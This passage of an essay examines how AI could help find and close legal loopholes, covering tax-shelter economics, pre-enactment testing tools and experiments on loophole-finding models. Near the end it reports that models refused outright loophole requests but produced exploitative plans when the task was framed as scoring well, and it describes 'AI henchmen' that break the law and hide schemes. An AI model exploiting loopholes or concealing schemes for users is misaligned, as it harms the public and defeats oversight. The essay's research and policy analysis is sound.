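That standard gives less protection to a scheme without economic substance. Since 2010, taxpayers who lose on that ground have owed a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they didn't adequately disclose the scheme, however reasonable their legal argument seemed. But they owe it only if they are caught. Suppose a scheme saves $1 million and a court would reject it four times out of five.

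| | Chance of a challenge | Penalty if it fails | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer hides the scheme | 10% | 40% | $888,000 |
| Taxpayer discloses the scheme | 80% | 20% | $232,000 |

*Illustrative figures. They leave out interest, advisers' fees and the separate penalty for failing to disclose.*

A scheme that would usually lose in court can therefore be worth trying, so disclosure matters. US taxpayers must report certain transactions, including any "substantially similar" to one the IRS has listed as tax avoidance. According to Freeman Law's *What are Tax Shelter Penalties?*, the penalty for not reporting is generally 75% of the tax saved, although the statute also sets dollar limits. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme think taxpayers would probably have to report o1-preview's scheme. In 2022, however, a federal appeals court struck down one of the IRS's listing notices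 because the agency had issued it without inviting public comment.

Even when the IRS challenges a scheme, a court ruling can take many years. One partnership claimed a deduction of more than $743 million for 2012, and it was February 2026 before tax lawyers commented on the Tax Court's decision to disallow most of it.

AI could lengthen the queue for court hearings. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) argues that cheaper legal work will make settlements rarer. Suppose that in a dispute over $100,000, the plaintiff expects a 60% chance of winning and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 40%. If a trial costs each side $20,000, the plaintiff will accept anything above $40,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000 each, the plaintiff wants at least $55,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $45,000, so they go to court. Thompson adds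 that overwhelmed courts might raise their fees or make it harder to sue. Cheaper litigation would also help a tax authority or a lender challenge more loopholes, but judges would still have to hear the cases.

Some flaws can cause harm without a lawsuit, such as the legal zero-days that Sadler and Sherburn describe. Their full definition also requires the flaw to take effect without an official's decision and the disruption to come from outside the legal system, which excludes disruptive new statutes. Besides Australia's dual-citizenship crisis, they cite New Zealand's discovery in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, an error that invalidated many appointments.

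Only part of the Australian case bypassed the courts. Two senators resigned in July 2017 without waiting for a ruling, but the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce, stayed in office until the High Court disqualified him that October. The government had urged the court to spare politicians who did not know they held a second citizenship, but the court refused and applied the constitution's wording. Judges may decline to interpret a text generously even when they can, and here their ruling added to the disruption.

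Sadler and Sherburn's test of AI models provides little evidence of how courts would respond, because it did not assess whether a judge would have read the broken provisions sensibly.

The German findings show another limit of the objection, because a wrong citation can void a rule even when the rule's purpose is clear. A court can decide that the citation was good enough, but if it wasn't, the court must enforce the formal requirement, and the person exploiting the flaw wins because of judicial review.

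### The price of relying on standards

Legislatures could give judges more discretion by writing more standards and fewer detailed rules, but this would make the law less predictable. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule once, while advisers and judges have to work out what a standard requires whenever a case comes up. Rules therefore tend to cost less when the conduct is frequent, and standards tend to cost less when it is rare and varied.

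A broad anti-avoidance standard has made sense because elaborate tax schemes have been rare and varied. If AI systems produced thousands of different schemes, each would need its own judgment, and the standard would lose much of its cost advantage.

Honest taxpayers are also harmed when they can't rely on the wording of a tax rule. In *Deans Knight*, one judge dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test of control and that taxpayers should be able to rely on it. Without that certainty, a company planning an ordinary merger might have to buy more legal advice, or abandon a plan that the legislature would have allowed.

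A year before Kaplow's article, Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan questioned this trade-off in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). They studied British efforts to stop companies from keeping debts off their balance sheets. They doubted that detailed rules deliver the certainty people expect, because well-advised companies contest what the rules mean and design transactions around them. But they did not think broad standards would solve the problem either. Businesses ask what a standard allows, regulators issue guidance, and the guidance gradually becomes a set of rules that companies can work around.

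*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) is more optimistic about general principles. The article concerns new technology rather than loopholes, and argues that long-standing principles of contract and tort adapt better than "bespoke but brittle rules". Judges can refine those principles case by case, without predicting every future invention. This may work for a dispute over careless driving or a defective product, but a tax code also needs rates, dates and thresholds, because millions of people have to calculate what they owe without asking a judge.

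## Will AI help those who exploit rules more than those who write them?

A tax code needs exact rules, so its drafters have good reason to look for the gaps themselves. Tax planners and drafters can use the same AI search, so which group it helps more depends largely on who uses it first and what each can do with the results.

### Testing rules before they take effect

In *Shelter Check* (2022), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed software that would search a draft law for loopholes before anyone could use them. They later gave the same name to their dataset of tax schemes.

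In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court ruled for a taxpayer, then checked that it had not approved "some sort of exotic tax shelter". The judges lacked the expertise and resources to check properly and covered the question in two paragraphs. A clerk using Shelter Check could upload the draft opinion, and the software would look for ways to combine it with existing law to save tax. If it found one, the judges could narrow the ruling. Congressional staff could test bills in the same way, and the IRS could test its regulations and rulings.

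An IRS ruling from 1974 illustrates what such a check might catch. The IRS decided that a company which swaps its own shares for shares in another company counts, for tax purposes, as having paid nothing for them. This would normally hurt taxpayers, because a lower purchase price means a larger taxable profit on a later sale. But another provision taxed US companies when their foreign subsidiaries acquired US property, and it based the taxable amount on the property's cost. The accounting firm PwC combined the two rules. A client's foreign subsidiary gave cash and its own shares to a new US company in the same group, and received shares that supposedly had a cost of zero. This moved the cash to the United States, and PwC said no tax was due. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the strategy came to light. If it had foreseen the problem in 1974, it could have limited the ruling to swaps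 that involved only shares.

Some loopholes hold up in court, so the best chance to stop them is to check a law before it passes. Congress had exempted certain export companies from tax on their commissions, and in 1997 it created a retirement account that grows tax-free. Business owners used these accounts to own export companies, and their businesses then paid those companies tax-deductible commissions. The IRS objected, but in 2017 a federal appeals court allowed the arrangement because Congress had enacted both provisions. Blair-Stanek and colleagues think their software could have alerted Congress to the combination in 1997.

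A new rule is also much quicker to test than the whole of existing law. Suppose tax law consists of 100,000 statutes, regulations, rulings and cases, and every scheme combines two of them. Adding a rule creates 100,000 new pairs to check, whereas existing law already contains 100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or nearly 5 billion. Tax planners can run the same smaller search as soon as the new rule is published, so the drafters' main advantage is that they see the text first and can still change it.

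Blair-Stanek and colleagues would rather have the software flag too many schemes than too few, because tax lawyers are good at rejecting implausible schemes but bad at foreseeing new ones. By that standard, the models in their 2025 tests were not ready, since even the best usually failed to devise a working scheme. If such a model found no loopholes in a bill, that would be weak evidence that none existed, though newer models probably miss fewer.

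Governments also have powers that a software company lacks. They can forbid an activity unless they have licensed it, require people to report unfamiliar arrangements, and test a rule in private for a year before publishing it. A rich government could outspend almost any private opponent on computing, although Blair-Stanek and colleagues expected tax advisers to afford a full search of existing law more easily than the IRS. Licensing and close monitoring suit a few high-stakes rules, but licensing every commercial arrangement would obstruct far more honest business than avoidance.

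In his Belfer Center essay, Schneier points out that a watchdog group or a journalist could use AI to test a bill for loopholes as easily as a legislator could. The loopholes would then become part of the public debate, though he concedes that this would not guarantee a fix. Some loopholes are deliberate. The 2017 US tax law, for example, included a special break for oil and gas investment partnerships, and even if software exposes a provision like that, its supporters can still vote to keep it.

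Schneier expects defenders to win after a dangerous transition. He bases this on software, where companies can test new code before release but cannot always repair old code. The transition could last much longer in law. The tax break for export companies was more than twenty years old when Congress created the retirement accounts, and it was still reducing people's taxes two decades later.

### Why exploiters may move first

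A bank or an accounting firm can start using a new model within days. A government agency usually has to go through procurement and security reviews first, and tends to be more cautious. The firm can also read the agency's published rules, while keeping its own schemes in private files. In Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*, Blair-Stanek said the big accounting firms might already be building loophole-finders, "and we have no idea about it." Blair-Stanek was expressing a fear, not reporting a finding, as was Schneier in a later statement about the banks.

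To reduce the secrecy, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI tools unavailable to the general public. The IRS already requires reports on similar grounds, for instance when an adviser makes a client keep a strategy confidential. They limited the duty to private tools to spare lawyers who use ordinary legal databases and spreadsheets. This limit now looks like a loophole, because anyone can subscribe to a model far more capable than those of 2022, and o1-preview, which devised the trust-fund scheme, was a public product.

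Regulatory arbitrage means structuring a deal to get better legal treatment without changing its economic substance. In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), the legal scholar Victor Fleischer described what limits it. A company that tries it has to pay lawyers, set up new entities, learn how the rules work and find out whether it can rely on the other party. Its advisers may care more about their fee than about its interests, and its investors may struggle to understand the resulting structure.

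AI reduces some of these costs more than others. A model can research the rules and draft the documents cheaply, and a client can use one to check an adviser's claims. But AI can't supply the other parties a scheme needs. The trust-fund scheme needs other participants who will accept a taxable gain, and J.Crew needed creditors who would take its new notes.

Cheaper advice could still change who finds avoidance worthwhile. If a scheme costs $100,000 to set up and saves 5% of one year's income, it pays only for people who earn more than $2 million a year. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, it pays for anyone who earns more than $20,000. Many rules may work today only because the people they bind cannot afford to get around them, so nobody knows how well those rules would work if those people had good advice.

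A tax scheme with a million users is easier to spot, though, than one that a bank sells to ten clients. Machine learning can pick out unusual patterns in tax returns, and the IRS already uses it for this. The method works only after enough people have used a scheme and filed their returns, which may take years.

*The life cycle of a tax loophole* (Fountain and Loricchio, 2026) traces a loophole with a few hundred users to a 2008 tax treaty between the United States and Malta. Maltese law treats retirement accounts generously, and the treaty arguably extended this treatment to Americans. Advisers told wealthy clients to put assets that had risen in value, such as Google stock, into Maltese accounts and to start withdrawing the money tax-free at 50. Loricchio's sources estimate that billions of dollars went in. The IRS began looking into the accounts in 2021, and late that year the two governments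 declared that Americans could not use them this way.

Carolyn Schenck, an IRS lawyer on the case, called that "pretty fast". It was fast once the IRS had started looking, but the treaty was by then thirteen years old. Advisers may not have spotted the loophole at once, but much of the delay probably came from the IRS not knowing about it. Checking the treaty before signature could have helped more than a faster patch. The patch was also easier than most, because the two governments could issue a joint statement instead of waiting for Congress to amend a statute.

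The IRS's *Malta Personal Retirement Scheme Listed Transaction* (2023) proposed adding these schemes to the list of transactions that taxpayers must report. According to the episode summary for NPR's *The leaked tapes that show how the rich avoid taxes*, the industry then stepped in to save the loophole, with help from a high-ranking Trump administration official.

Governments are sometimes slow even to begin responding to a loophole. Investors can exchange assets that have risen in value for shares in a new exchange-traded fund, which lets them rebalance without immediately owing capital gains tax. In February, Bloomberg's *Treasury Takes Aim at Booming ETF Move That's Slashing Tax Bills* (2026) called this one of the industry's fastest-growing tax strategies and reported that the Treasury was in early discussions about it. Officials were still reviewing such transactions in late July, according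 to The 40 Act Blog, published by a law firm.

### Patches that miss the mechanism

Even a quick fix to a rule can fail if it restricts the wrong thing. In 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay under that limit. The government tightened its limits in 2023, Nvidia responded with the H20, and in 2025 the government introduced a new licensing requirement. The designers could see from each numerical limit exactly what to avoid. These export controls are also among the rules that bind AI itself, the kind Raskin feared people would undermine first.

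Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they extended the training and patching from ten rounds to 100 in five simulated settings based on real regulations. Scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. In the drug-patent and credit-card settings, it reused the same underlying trick and adapted its plans to the wording of the patches.

This happened because many of the patches addressed the wording of a plan rather than the mechanism that made it work. Suppose a bank pays a bonus to anyone who opens a credit card, and people collect the bonus and cancel. If the bank takes the bonus back from anyone who cancels within six months, people will cancel in the seventh. If it pays the bonus gradually as customers use the card, they gain nothing by leaving early.

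Liu and colleagues also tried heavier penalties, increasing the points a plan could lose up to twentyfold. This delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model found overall.

These results support only limited conclusions about real legislatures. The 100-round experiment covered only five settings. AI wrote the patches one at a time, whereas a legislature can redraft a whole provision, and the experiment had no judge to reject a plan that merely avoided the latest wording. The growing count of loopholes may include many versions of the same trick. If scores peaked early, the later loopholes were generally worth less, so the patches did achieve something. But the experiment does suggest that governments can't simply automate patching, and that someone still has to work out why a loophole exists.

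Liu and colleagues suggest using their method to test rules before they take effect, but say human experts would need to verify what the model finds.

### What can AI developers do?

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but in Liu and colleagues' tests, refusals depended on how harmful a request sounded. The models often refused when asked outright for loopholes but almost never refused when asked to score well under a set of rules, even though the plans they wrote for that task exploited loopholes.

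Asking the model to review its own plans did not solve the problem either. On average, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found. It was reliable when a plan raised an explicit legal or ethical issue, but it often missed procedural ambiguities and loopholes that arise from how institutions interact, the kind the "Double Irish" relied on.

Stricter refusals would also hinder defenders. An official who wants to test a draft and a planner who wants to exploit it ask nearly the same question, and the model may be unable to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues recommend monitoring outcomes as well as filtering requests, because a plan can consist entirely of permitted steps that do harm only in combination. This seems right, but a developer rarely sees the outcome, which may be a tax return filed a year later.

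In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out computer tasks as well as a human expert can, should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the user and they expect to get away with it. Developers would not have to translate statutes into code, since current models can read and reason about them in ordinary language. The researchers want the law to require testing before agents are deployed for high-stakes uses, above all in government. They also suggest letting people escape a disadvantageous contract that an AI henchman induced them to sign.

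A law-following agent that checked only the wording of the law would still exploit a loophole, because a loophole complies with the wording by definition. But O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to make a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law, not merely to rationalize what the user wants. One option they consider is for the agent to predict how a court would rule.

That option would cover a good deal of tax avoidance. A court would probably reject o1-preview's trust-fund scheme, so an agent bound by tax law should decline to carry it out. The agent would also have to ignore the chance that nobody challenges the scheme, whereas a henchman would hide it and bet on the IRS not noticing.

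An AI that relies on predictions of how courts would rule could still exploit any loophole that the courts accept. It could have helped the business owners put export companies into their retirement accounts, since they won their case. It could also help a borrower use a gap in a loan agreement if a court would hold the lenders to the wording. Predictions are less useful for rules that seldom come before a judge, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this problem for many of the rules that bind the executive branch.

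The duty might not cover tax law at all. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws agents should have to follow, and they consider the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law much more important than niche areas. They are also open to letting agents take some legal risks. An agent that helped a taxpayer with a doubtful but properly disclosed position might not be breaking any law.

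Developers could go further and train agents to respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording. However, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to values chosen by developers because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it. An agent would lose much of that legitimacy if its developer's view of a statute's purpose led it to refuse a plan the courts would allow. Even the judges in *Deans Knight* disagreed about what Parliament had intended, and a software company is in no better position to decide.
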